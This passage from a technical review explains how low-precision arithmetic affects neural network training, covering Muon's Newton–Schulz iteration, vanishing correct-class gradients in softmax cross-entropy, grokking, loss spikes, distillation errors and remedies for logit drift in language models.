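Some optimisers for large models also use curvature-like information but treat each weight matrix as a whole. For each weight matrix with gradient $G$, Shampoo keeps running sums of $GG^{\mathsf T}$ and $G^{\mathsf T}G$ and multiplies $G$ by their inverse fourth roots. SOAP builds on the same idea.

Inverse roots are sensitive to rounding because they depend most on the smallest eigenvalues. Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues 1 and $10^{-6}$. Rounding its entries to BF16 can shift both by about 0.004. If the smaller eigenvalue becomes 0.004, its inverse fourth root is about 4 instead of 32. If it becomes negative, it has no real fourth root. Adding a small constant to the diagonal prevents negative eigenvalues but also limits how much the optimiser can enlarge steps in flat directions.

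Muon needs less accuracy. It writes the running average of the gradients as $M=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and steps along $UV^{\mathsf T}$, called the polar factor of $M$. In effect, it replaces every nonzero singular value with 1. Computing the decomposition directly is slow on a GPU, so the original version used the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix products:

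$$X_0=\frac{M}{\|M\|_F},\qquad X_{t+1}=\tfrac32X_t-\tfrac12X_tX_t^{\mathsf T}X_t.$$

Dividing $M$ by $\|M\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, makes every singular value at most 1. Each iteration then turns a singular value $x$ into $\tfrac32x-\tfrac12x^3$.

Small singular values grow only by about half per iteration. A value of 0.01 reaches 0.08 after five iterations and takes 13 to get within 2% of 1. Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon with several colleagues, found a polynomial that starts faster:

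$$p(x)=3.4445x-4.7750x^3+2.0315x^5.$$

Muon's iteration raises a singular value from 0.01 to 0.70 in five steps. The value never settles at 1, and its error levels off at about 0.3, but Muon still works well.

BF16 is precise enough for an approximation this coarse. Newton–Schulz also corrects errors in the singular values, because it turns a value of $1+e$ into about $1-1.5e^2$. An error of 0.4% shrinks to 0.002% in the next iteration, so only the last few roundings matter.

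In *The Polar Express*, Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025) choose a different polynomial for each iteration. Given a range that contains all the singular values, they find the polynomial that brings the whole range closest to 1, compute the new range and repeat. They prove that the resulting sequence has the smallest possible worst-case error for its length. The polynomials depend only on the initial range, so a program can compute them once in advance.

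Rounding in BF16 can push a singular value just above the range for which a polynomial was designed, where the iteration may no longer converge. Amsel and colleagues leave a margin by dividing the input by 1.01. Their method reached a validation loss of 3.340 on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens, compared with 3.398 for Jordan's polynomial. This gain comes from a better approximation, not from more precise arithmetic.

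Muon's iteration can't correct errors in direction. Rounding $M$ to BF16 scrambles the singular directions whose singular values are below roughly 0.4% of the largest, and Muon then scales them up to about the same size as the rest. These directions are probably mostly minibatch noise, which would explain why the loss of accuracy does little harm.

Tang and colleagues' theorem also suggests that Muon needs less precision than Adam. For $T$ steps, it requires relative errors of order $1/\sqrt T$ in the weights and gradients. At 100,000 steps that is about 0.3%, which is close to BF16's unit roundoff. The theorem assumes an exact polar factor, so it doesn't cover errors in the iteration that computes it. In their 26-million-parameter language model, Muon tolerated short significands better than AdamW, a common variant of Adam. However, the Muon runs still used AdamW to update the embeddings,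 output layer and normalisation gains.

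## Cross-entropy loss on confident predictions

Adam enlarges small gradients, along with any rounding errors in them. In classifiers and language models, these errors can arise at the start of the backward pass, when the program computes the gradient of the loss. They do the most harm when the network assigns the right answer a probability close to 1.

### Softmax and overflow

A classifier has one logit per class, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, just as a language model has one per possible next token. With $t$ as the correct class, the softmax probabilities and the loss, called cross-entropy, are

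$$q_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad L=-\log q_t=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-z_t.$$

A program that follows these formulas literally can overflow at moderate logits, because $e^z$ exceeds the largest FP16 number once $z$ passes about 11.1, and the largest FP32 or BF16 number once $z$ passes about 88.7. In *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) tested 2,500 sets of logits from a network that reads handwritten digits, with values between about −19 and 20. In FP16, the literal log-sum-exp formula returned infinity for 475 of the sets.

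Standard libraries subtract the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating. This divides the softmax numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change, a property known as shift invariance. The largest exponential is then exactly 1 and the rest are at most 1, so none can overflow. Some may underflow to zero, but those are negligible next to 1.

The subtraction adds a little rounding error. A relative error of $u$ in a shifted logit of −20 causes a relative error of $20u$ in its exponential. But the exponentials with the largest relative errors are the smallest, so they contribute least to the sum. In the FP16 test, the logarithm of the sum had the same error with and without the subtraction in 92% of the cases that did not overflow. However, Blanchard and colleagues advise against a common variant that avoids the division by computing $q_k$ as $\exp(z_k-\log\sum_j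 e^{z_j})$. Any absolute error in that exponent becomes a relative error in the probability.

### Why the gradient sums to zero

The derivative of $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $q_k$. The term $-z_t$ adds −1 for the correct class. If $p$ is the target distribution, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the gradient is

$$g_k=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=q_k-p_k.$$

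Both $q$ and $p$ sum to 1, so the entries of $g$ sum to zero. This also follows from shift invariance, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the slope in that direction is zero. A gradient descent step on the logits therefore raises the correct logit by exactly as much as it lowers all the others combined.

### How the correct class loses its gradient

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, measure a network's confidence by the margin

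$$m=z_t-\log\sum_{j\ne t}e^{z_j}.$$

When the correct logit is the largest, subtracting it turns the sum of exponentials into $1+e^{-m}$. The probability of the correct class is then $1/(1+e^{-m})$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. For a large margin, a standard program proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the exponentials of the wrong classes accurately. Together they come to $e^{-m}$.
2. It adds them to 1. Absorption makes the sum exactly 1 if $e^{-m}$ is below the unit roundoff $2^{-p}$, where $p$ is here the number of significand digits.
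3. It computes the loss as $\log 1=0$ and the probability $q_t$ as 1.
4. It computes the gradient of the correct logit as $1-1=0$.
5. It computes the other gradients as $e^{z_k-z_t}/1$. These remain accurate, because their numerators were never added to 1.

*Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) derives the threshold $m>p\ln 2$ from this argument. The table gives this threshold for four formats.

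| Format | Significand digits $p$ | Correct class loses its gradient above | Combined probability of the wrong classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | $m=5.5$ | 0.4% |
| FP16 | 11 | $m=7.6$ | 0.05% |
| FP32 | 24 | $m=16.6$ | $6\times10^{-8}$ |
| FP64 | 53 | $m=36.7$ | $1.1\times10^{-16}$ |

In FP32, the gradient for a wrong class stays nonzero until its exponential underflows, which happens only when its logit is roughly 90 to 100 below the correct class's.

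Barron and colleagues give the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. The margin is $18-\ln 2\approx 17.3$, just above the FP32 threshold.

| | Correct class | Wrong class | Wrong class | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 9 | −9 | −9 | |
| Exponential after the shift | 1 | $1.52\times10^{-8}$ | $1.52\times10^{-8}$ | 1 in FP32 |
| Exact gradient | $-3.05\times10^{-8}$ | $1.52\times10^{-8}$ | $1.52\times10^{-8}$ | 0 |
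| Standard FP32 gradient | 0 | $1.52\times10^{-8}$ | $1.52\times10^{-8}$ | $3.05\times10^{-8}$ |

The rounded probability is off by $3\times10^{-8}$, about half the unit roundoff. Blanchard and colleagues warned that $1+e^{-m}$ can round to 1 and recommended the function log1p for the loss, but they considered the plain sum safe for the probabilities. It is safe for the probabilities but not for the gradient, because the backward pass subtracts 1 from $q_t$, and rounding has already removed the small difference that this subtraction should return.

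*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) named this fault Softmax Collapse. The paper puts the absorption limit in FP32 at $2^{-23}$, the full spacing above 1, which gives a threshold of $23\ln2\approx15.9$. That limit would be correct if the hardware truncated, but under round to nearest, a term added to 1 is lost only if it is at most half that spacing. For example, $1+0.75\times2^{-23}$ rounds to $1+2^{-23}$.

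*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also puts the threshold near 16, but applies it to the gap between the two largest logits instead of the margin. The two measures can differ a lot when there are many classes. With 1,000 wrong classes at equal logits, a gap of 18 corresponds to a margin of only 11.1.

### Stalled generalisation

Margins grow this large when training continues long after the network fits all its examples. Multiplying all the logits by a constant above 1 then lowers the loss without changing any predictions. With two classes, a logit of 2 for the correct class and 0 for the other gives a loss of 0.127. Doubling the logits lowers the loss to 0.018, and multiplying them by ten makes it zero in FP32. Prieto and colleagues found that once the network fits all its examples, the weight updates align closely with the direction that only scales the logits, with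 a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer.

"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" studies how rounding error in the softmax affects grokking, where a network memorises its training data and starts to generalise only much later. The main task was addition modulo 113, using a small network without weight decay (a term that shrinks every weight slightly at each step). With enough training data, accuracy on unseen sums began to rise, then stopped rising when the correct-class gradients began to vanish. This happened earliest in FP16, later in FP32, and latest with softmax in FP64. When the training data contained only 40% of all possible sums, accuracy never began to rise, even in FP64.

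To test whether the missing gradients were preventing generalisation, one experiment removed the correct-class gradients from step 6,000 on in a network that was generalising. Generalisation stopped. The test does not perfectly isolate the effect of these gradients, because multiplying the correct logits by zero to remove them also changes the probabilities of the other classes.

Their other evidence comes from preventing the collapse. StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with

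$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & x\ge0,\\ 1/(1-x) & x<0,\end{cases}$$

which grows and shrinks far more slowly. With it, networks generalised without weight decay on tasks where they otherwise only memorised. StableMax is more useful as a diagnostic than as a general replacement, since it lowered accuracy on the image collection ImageNet from 69.3% to 65.9%. A modified optimiser that removes the part of the gradient parallel to the weights also led to quick generalisation, and it cost only 0.4 points on ImageNet.

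### Loss spikes

Networks trained for a very long time can also show a repeating instability. The loss sits near zero, jumps to roughly the level of random guessing, falls, and later jumps again. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) described the cycle in *The Slingshot Mechanism*: the weights of the last layer grow quickly, the loss spikes, and the growth levels off. The researchers observed it with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp but not with SGD.

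Thilak and colleagues explained the spikes by optimisation dynamics alone. Consider a function with curvature $h$ and an optimiser that takes steps of $\eta g/(|g|+\varepsilon)$. Near the minimum, $|g|$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the step is about $\eta g/\varepsilon$ and the optimiser is stable only if

$$h<\frac{2\varepsilon}{\eta}.$$

At a learning rate of 0.001 and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the curvature limit is $2\times10^{-5}$. On this account, the weights drift until the curvature exceeds the limit, and the optimiser then moves them abruptly into a different region. Consistent with this, the curvature along the update peaked around each spike, and raising $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ ended the spikes.

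In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) induced such spikes in a one-layer transformer by lowering the precision of the loss calculation, an early hint of a numerical cause. Liu and colleagues instead raised the precision, converting only the logits to FP64 to compute the loss and leaving the weights and the rest of the network in FP32, and the spikes disappeared. The exact loss function and its curvature are the same in both cases, so curvature alone cannot explain the spikes.

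Limiting every logit to within 100 of the largest prevents underflow in FP32. The spikes persisted under this limit, so underflow did not cause them. A network with 20 hidden units had spikes both early and late in training, and FP64 removed only the late ones, so the early ones probably did come from curvature.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the curvature of the cross-entropy loss vanishes as predictions approach certainty, so curvature can't cause late spikes. This argument is weaker than their experiments, because stability under Adam depends on the curvature divided by $\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon$, and that divisor also shrinks late in training.

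### From a missing gradient to a spike

Liu and colleagues propose an explanation that starts from the zero-sum property. The last layer computes each logit as $z_k=W_k\cdot h$, where $h$ is the feature vector from the previous layer and $W_k$ holds the weights for class $k$. The gradient for $W_k$ is $g_kh$, where $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_k$. In exact arithmetic the $g_k$ sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes $\bar W$, the average of the $W_k$ over all classes.

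Once absorption has removed $g_t$, the remaining gradients sum to $\rho$, the total probability of the wrong classes. If $\mu$ is the average feature vector, each step now moves the average weights by

$$\Delta\bar W=-\frac{\eta\rho}{K}\,\mu.$$

The gradient for the features in turn gains a component $\rho\bar W$, which pushes $\mu$ away from $\bar W$. The two vectors end up pointing in opposite directions, and each makes the other grow by a factor of $1+\eta\rho/\sqrt K$ per step. The proof assumes that the features of each class have nearly merged into one point, that $\rho$ hardly changes, and that training can move the features freely.

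With ordinary gradient descent, this growth would be too slow to notice, at about $10^{-11}$ per step for $\eta=0.001$, ten classes and $\rho=3\times10^{-8}$. Adam's denominator shrinks with the gradients, which speeds up the growth. At $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the effective learning rate can approach $10^5$, which makes the growth about 0.1% per step. When Liu and colleagues switched from Adam to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of $10^5$, the spike came at about the same time, but training never recovered.

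The growth eventually pushes the margins of some examples back below the threshold, and their correct-class gradients suddenly return. Liu and colleagues estimate the resulting step for $\eta=0.001$, $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$. Before the spike, the typical gradient is $3\times10^{-9}$, and the returning one is about $1.2\times10^{-7}$. Adam's averages become

$$m=0.9\,(3\times10^{-9})+0.1\,(1.2\times10^{-7})\approx1.5\times10^{-8},$$

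$$\sqrt v=\sqrt{0.95\,(3\times10^{-9})^2+0.05\,(1.2\times10^{-7})^2}\approx2.7\times10^{-8}.$$

The step is therefore about $0.001\times1.5/(2.7+1)=4\times10^{-4}$. In the experiment, the updates at the spike clustered around $\pm4\times10^{-4}$, about 40 times the usual size.

Subtracting the average from the logit gradients, which restores the zero sum, removed the spikes. Batch normalisation, which subtracts $\mu$, also removed them when placed directly before the last layer. Spikes appeared in all 20 runs with four kinds of image classifier, but not with ResNet18, a network with residual connections, where $\rho$ fell too fast for the feedback to build up.

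Full-batch training makes visible spikes much more likely. In smaller batches, some examples usually stay below the threshold, and their gradients keep Adam's denominators from shrinking. When Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier with batches of 256, about half the examples had a loss of exactly zero after a million steps, but there were no spikes. In a 110-million-parameter language model, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had zero loss, many of them in fixed phrases such as "example.org". Zero-loss tokens alone do not explain why the logits of language models grow in long runs.

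van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, provide independent evidence from networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. With cross-entropy, the loss became unstable in 32-bit arithmetic and stayed smooth in 64-bit arithmetic. They also trained with a squared-error loss, which involves no softmax, and the loss still became unstable under Adam's default settings. Raising $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ prevented this, as did a variant of Adam whose denominator cannot shrink. Adam's small denominators can therefore destabilise training without any fault in the softmax, so Thilak and colleagues were right about part of the mechanism.

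The same experiments explain why earlier work had found that networks appeared to become robust to adversarial attacks after very long training. These attacks alter an image slightly to change the network's answer. The usual attack follows the gradient of the loss, which rounding had made useless in these networks. When Van den Beemt and colleagues scaled down the logits before computing the gradient, a ResNet18 that had seemed robust misclassified almost every attacked image. This network had no normalisation layers, and 64-bit arithmetic only delayed the problem, because its logits grew too large for both formats within a million steps.

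### The repaired loss

More digits only raise the threshold, whereas Barron and colleagues remove it by never adding the small sum to 1 where its digits matter. With $S=e^{-m}$ for the exponentials of the wrong classes,

$$S=\sum_{j\ne t}e^{z_j-z_t},\qquad L=\mathrm{log1p}(S),\qquad g_t=-\frac{S}{1+S}.$$

The denominator may still round to 1, but this no longer matters because $S$ is also in the numerator. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, the formulas give a loss of $3.05\times10^{-8}$ and the exact gradient from the table. Programmers don't need to code the gradient by hand. The correct logit enters the formula only through the differences $z_j-z_t$, so automatic differentiation computes its gradient as minus the sum of the other logits' gradients.

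If a wrong class has the largest logit, $S$ can overflow. The program then takes $b$ as the largest of the differences $z_j-z_t$ and zero, and computes

$$L=b+\mathrm{log1p}\Big(\sum_{j\ne t}e^{z_j-z_t-b}+\mathrm{expm1}(-b)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{expm1}(x)$ is a library function that computes $e^x-1$ accurately for small $x$.

In tests on modular arithmetic, the repaired loss removed the spikes. One test used $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97, without weight decay and with an unusually small $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-16}$. Both versions reached a test accuracy of 61%. The standard loss then hit the FP32 threshold at around step 1,250, and a spike cut its accuracy to 23%, while the repaired version went on to 85%. On addition modulo 31, with weight decay and the default $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the standard loss reached 94% on average and the repaired one 100%.

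Spikes can also help, which explains why Thilak and colleagues saw them alongside grokking. If a network has layer normalisation before its output and no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights without changing the logits. Later steps are then smaller relative to the weights, which is like lowering the learning rate.

### Where the margin settles

With the repaired loss and weight decay, the margin stops growing at a value that depends on Adam's $\varepsilon$. AdamW with weight decay $\lambda$ stops changing a weight $\theta$ when

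$$\frac{g}{|g|+\varepsilon}+\lambda\theta=0.$$

When the gradient is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, this gives $|g|\approx\varepsilon\lambda|\theta|$. Gradients shrink in proportion to $e^{-m}$, so, apart from a constant that depends on the weights, the margin settles at

$$m^*\approx\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

For $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, Adam's default, this is 18.4, just above the FP32 threshold of 16.6, so FP32 training reaches the fault. With $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, the margin settles at about 16.1, just below the threshold. Without weight decay, nothing balances the gradient and the margin keeps growing.

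Barron and colleagues tested the prediction on addition modulo 31 with weight decay. Each cell gives the test accuracy, with the final margin in brackets.

| Loss | $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ | $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$ | $\varepsilon=10^{-16}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, BF16 | 100.0% (17.9) | 99.8% (27.4) | 98.9% (36.8) |
| Repaired, FP32 | 100.0% (17.9) | 99.6% (27.4) | 99.0% (36.8) |
| Standard, BF16 | 93.3% (5.1) | 94.9% (5.6) | 94.2% (5.8) |
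| Standard, FP32 | 94.3% (13.0) | 96.4% (15.1) | 96.5% (12.7) |
| Standard, FP64 | 100.0% (17.9) | 100.0% (27.4) | 97.2% (30.1) |
| Zero-sum correction of Liu and colleagues, FP32 | 97.9% (17.0) | 48.9% (18.9) | 49.3% (18.9) |
| StableMax, FP32 | 97.3% (3,200) | 95.6% (5,661) | 97.3% (6,313) |

The margins are stronger evidence than the accuracies because they closely match the predicted 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8 wherever the precision allows, while the accuracy of the standard loss varied by about five percentage points between runs. Each figure averages three to five runs.

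The zero-sum correction stops the spikes but doesn't restore the lost information. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, it turns the faulty gradient into $(-1.02,\,0.51,\,0.51)\times10^{-8}$, a third of the exact one. With 31 classes and equal logits for all the wrong ones, the corrected gradient would be 1/31 of the exact one.

Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. But the repaired functions take almost no extra time, so a library could adopt them even if they rarely help.

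### Cancellation in distillation

The gradient $q-p$ can also lose precision when $p$ comes from a second network. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities. Standard code computes the student's $q$ and the teacher's $p$ separately, then subtracts them. As $q$ approaches $p$, their leading digits cancel, leaving mostly rounding error.

Barron and colleagues give an example in FP32 with teacher logits of 2, 1 and 0. The student's first logit is about $10^{-7}$ lower than the teacher's, and its second is about $10^{-7}$ higher.

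| | First logit | Second logit | Third logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | $-4.60\times10^{-8}$ | $4.14\times10^{-8}$ | $0.45\times10^{-8}$ |
| Standard FP32 gradient | $-5.96\times10^{-8}$ | $1.45\times10^{-8}$ | $-0.11\times10^{-8}$ |

The second entry is just over a third of its correct value, and the third has the wrong sign. Even identical logits can give a nonzero gradient, because the program computes $p$ and $q$ by slightly different sequences of operations.

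The repair starts from the differences between the logits, $\delta=z_{\text{student}}-z_{\text{teacher}}$, which are still accurate. It subtracts their average under $p$ and computes the logarithm of each ratio $q_k/p_k$:

$$d_k=\delta_k-\sum_i p_i\delta_i,\qquad s_k=d_k-\mathrm{log1p}\Big(\sum_i p_i\,\mathrm{expm1}(d_i)\Big).$$

The gradient is then $p_k\,\mathrm{expm1}(s_k)$, with a small correction that makes the entries sum to zero. If a ratio is far from 1, ordinary subtraction is accurate, so the program uses that instead.

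To see whether the error matters in training, Barron and colleagues gave a student the same weights as its teacher and trained it for 2,000 steps with Adam. The correct gradient is zero, so the weights should not change. With the standard loss in BF16, gradients of around $10^{-3}$ moved the weights away from the teacher's and lowered the student's accuracy. In FP32, the gradients were only about $10^{-8}$, but this is as large as Adam's $\varepsilon$, so the weights still changed a little. With the repaired loss, they did not change in any format. This setup makes the error as visible as possible, because a student that differs clearly from its teacher has much larger true gradients.

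### An error in the first published repair

Maaz checked both faults with property-based testing, in which a program generates random inputs and looks for one that violates a rule. One rule was that the derivatives of each softmax output must sum to zero. PyTorch's standard softmax violated it in FP64 for the logits 0 and 37, just beyond the threshold of 36.7. The other rule was that the gradient must be zero when the student and teacher logits are identical. PyTorch violated this rule for logits as ordinary as 0 and 1.

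The code that Barron and colleagues first published passed the distillation test but failed the other test for logits such as $10^{308}$ and $-10^{308}$. The difference between these logits overflows to minus infinity, so $S=0$. The code computed $\log S$ before the final logarithm, and although the probabilities were correctly 1 and 0, the derivative of $\log S$ at zero made the gradients NaN. Maaz's version directly computes $\mathrm{log1p}(S)$, which has derivative 1 at $S=0$.

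Logits of $10^{308}$ don't occur in sensible networks, but $S=0$ also occurs in ordinary attention. Language models hide later tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, which leaves the first token with a single finite logit. The faulty version would have given NaN gradients for that token at every training step. Barron and colleagues have since corrected the published code. They say the code behind their experiments never had the error, and an AI agent apparently introduced it while simplifying the code for the paper.

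## Growing output logits and late divergence in language models

Even an accurate loss function can't recover differences already missing from its input logits. A language model computes its logits in the output layer, which holds one weight vector, called an output embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of token $i$ is $z_i=e_i\cdot h$, where $e_i$ is its output embedding and $h$ is the hidden state from the last block. Over a long training run, all the logits can drift far from zero in the same direction. BF16 numbers of that size are widely spaced, so rounding makes the differences between the logits less accurate.

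Google researchers reported diverging logits in 2022 while training the PaLM language model. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced the problem in a model with only 2.4 million parameters by raising the learning rate to 0.1. Its logits became very negative towards the end of training.

### How Adam moves the average embedding

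The gradient for token $i$'s output embedding $e_i$ is $(q_i-p_i)h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state, $q$ the predicted distribution and $p$ the target. Because $q$ and $p$ each sum to 1, these gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so SGD never moves the average embedding $\bar e$, with or without momentum.

Adam divides each token's average gradient by $\sqrt v$, which differs between tokens. Suppose that in one coordinate the average gradients of three tokens are −2, 1 and 1, which sum to zero, and that the first token is more frequent, so its $\sqrt v$ is 4 while the others have 1. Adam's steps, in units of the learning rate, are then 0.5, −1 and −1, so the average embedding moves by −0.5.

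Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, found that $v$ is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs, so Adam enlarges the updates of rare tokens most. To test whether this causes the drift, they gave all output embeddings the same $v$, averaged over the vocabulary. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, this reduced the length of $\bar e$ from 82% to 3% of the average embedding's length and the loss from 3.03 to 2.97.

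### Why the drift matters only with rounding

The average logit is $\bar e\cdot h$. Subtracting $\bar e$ from every output embedding lowers all the logits by this amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The gradient for the output layer depends only on $q-p$ and $h$, so it doesn't change either. The gradient passed back to the rest of the network becomes

$$\sum_i (q_i-p_i)(e_i-\bar e)=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,e_i-\bar e\sum_i(q_i-p_i),$$

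and the last sum is zero. In exact arithmetic without weight decay, a model with a huge average logit would therefore train exactly like one whose average logit is zero.

BF16 numbers between 256 and 512 are spaced 2 apart. If two candidate words have logits of 300.8 and 299.2, the first should be about five times as likely as the second, but both logits round to 300, so the model assigns the words equal probability. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference. Logits of 300.9 and 301.1 become 300 and 302, which raises the ratio between the probabilities from 1.2 to 7.4. Subtracting the largest logit inside the softmax doesn't help, because the logits have already been rounded. If the logits averaged zero instead of 300, the first pair would be 0.8 and −0.8, where the BF16 spacing is only 0.004.

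Rounding does more damage when the average logit is large relative to the spread of the logits around it. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) measured the average and the spread during training, and found that the rounding error relative to the spread grew with the ratio of the average to the spread.

### Failures late in long runs

Chen and colleagues studied what they call time-bomb spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length, then the loss starts rising and never recovers. They trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens and models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion, about 12 and 28 times the compute-optimal amounts. They used peak learning rates from $3\times10^{-4}$ to 0.3, without weight decay. In the larger models, high learning rates produced much larger logits and, in several cases, late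 divergence.

For the smaller models, the team varied the precision of the output layer and left everything else in ordinary mixed precision. The layer ran in one of three ways:

- **FP32:** both the weights and the matrix product were in FP32.
- **Mixed BF16:** the weights and Adam's averages were in FP32, but the program rounded the weights to BF16 for the product.
- **All BF16:** the stored weights and Adam's averages were in BF16 too.

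The program measured the error by regularly recomputing the logits in FP32 from the same hidden states and taking the root mean square of the differences. It also compared the two probability distributions. The team counted a run as failed if three evaluations in a row in its second half gave a loss at least 0.01 above the best so far.

| Failed runs at a peak learning rate of | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
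|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All BF16 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed BF16 | not run | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| FP32 | not run | not run | not run | not run | 0 of 5 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the all-BF16 runs failed first and the mixed-precision runs failed later, while all five FP32 runs stayed stable. In both BF16 settings, the error in the logits grew by orders of magnitude before the loss rose. The logits also grew in FP32 without causing failure, which is strong evidence that the failure requires both logit growth and rounding error.

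The all-BF16 runs probably also lost small weight updates to rounding, since the spacing between adjacent BF16 values near the weights widens as the average embedding grows. The gap between the all-BF16 and mixed runs may therefore come partly from lost updates rather than from errors in the logits.

### Four remedies

The most common remedy, which the PaLM team introduced, penalises the log-normaliser, the logarithm of the sum $Z=\sum_j e^{z_j}$. It adds $\lambda\log^2 Z$ to the loss, usually with $\lambda=10^{-4}$, and is known as z-loss. Its gradient with respect to logit $i$ is

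$$2\lambda\,q_i\log Z.$$

This sums to $2\lambda\log Z$ over the vocabulary instead of zero, so the penalty pushes the common level of the logits back towards zero. At $\log Z=300$ the sum is 0.06. The factor $q_i$ makes the penalty act mainly on the logits of likely tokens, so it hardly affects a single logit that becomes very negative.

Centring removes the drift by subtracting the mean $\bar e$ from every output embedding after each step. The average logit is then exactly zero, and there is no constant to tune. A softer version adds $\lambda\|\bar e\|^2$ to the loss. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, compared these methods on models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. They measured how far the final loss was above the best one, averaged over the learning rates. For the largest model, this gap was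 0.41 without a remedy, 0.25 with weight decay, 0.11 with z-loss and 0.06 with either form of centring. It was 0.07 with soft-capping, which squeezes every logit into a range such as −30 to 30. Divergence is partly random, so small differences between these figures mean little.

A third option is to train the output layer using SGD with momentum and keep AdamW for the rest of the network. This preserves the zero sum, so the average embedding stays where it started, but rare tokens lose the larger steps Adam gives them. Chen and colleagues compensated with a separately tuned learning rate and a momentum of 0.99 instead of the usual 0.9, which multiplies a steady gradient by 100 instead of 10. In the 404-million-parameter models, this method stayed stable at the highest learning rate, where every AdamW variant failed, including those with centring or z-loss. With an all-BF16 output layer, however,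 SGD ended at a noticeably higher loss than centring or z-loss, possibly because rounding discarded many of its small updates.

The fourth remedy, an FP32 output layer, makes the rounding finer without reducing the drift. Near 300, the FP32 spacing is 0.00003. This remedy requires the most computing resources, because the output layer is one of the largest matrix products in the model and current chips compute FP32 products at only a fraction of their 16-bit speed. The logits also take up twice as much memory. For the study's batches of 131,072 tokens and a vocabulary of about 50,000, they take up 26 GB instead of 13 GB, spread over the processors.

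In the 28-million-parameter models, z-loss, centring and SGD each prevented the late failure in all five runs and kept the error in the logits small. Chen and colleagues conclude that the three methods work by limiting rounding error. This is plausible, but any method that keeps logits small also reduces their rounding error, even if it stabilises training for another reason. The comparison between precisions is better evidence because it changes the rounding without removing the drift.

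### The part played by the loss function

The missing correct-class gradient could also contribute to these failures. To test this, the team replaced the standard loss with Barron and colleagues' repaired cross-entropy. With an all-BF16 output layer, the repair delayed failure, but all five runs still failed. With mixed BF16, none of the five runs failed within 16 billion tokens, although their logits and rounding errors kept growing.

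The second result complicates the team's explanation. With the standard loss, all five mixed-precision runs had failed at the same learning rate. Rounding in the logits may therefore be enough to cause failure in all-BF16 runs, while in mixed precision the fault in the loss apparently contributes to it. Longer runs would show whether the repair prevents the mixed-precision failure or only delays it.

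Computing the loss in higher precision doesn't stop the logits from growing. When Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter language model for 100,000 steps, the average logit reached 183 with the loss in FP32 and 498 with the loss in FP64. They attribute the growth to the unequal frequencies of tokens, which make output embeddings and hidden states grow in the same direction. When rounding removes the correct-class gradient, it pushes the two in opposite directions, so rounding error may have limited the growth in the FP32 run.

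### How far the results carry over

Chen and colleagues designed their experiments to provoke failure. A learning rate of 0.1 is more than a hundred times the few ten-thousandths common in language-model training, and at 0.001 even the all-BF16 runs trained without failing. Most large runs also use weight decay, which delays the failure. However, some failures appeared only in longer runs, and companies now often train models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal. The team acknowledges that its findings may not transfer fully to larger models at normal settings.

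Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce the drift to very negative logits that Wortsman and colleagues had described, using models with 19 and 150 million parameters and two software frameworks, but their logits grew in the positive direction instead. They suspect that the original result depends on Google's TPU chips and the JAX software, or on details missing from the original paper. Chen and colleagues observed late failure on NVIDIA processors, so late failure in general doesn't require TPUs, but they also used JAX.

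### Other causes of loss spikes

Many loss spikes in pretraining are short, and the run recovers. PaLM's largest version had about 20 spikes. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team handled each one by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batch that had triggered it. The same batches caused no spike when the team replayed them from a different checkpoint, so bad data can't have been the cause alone.

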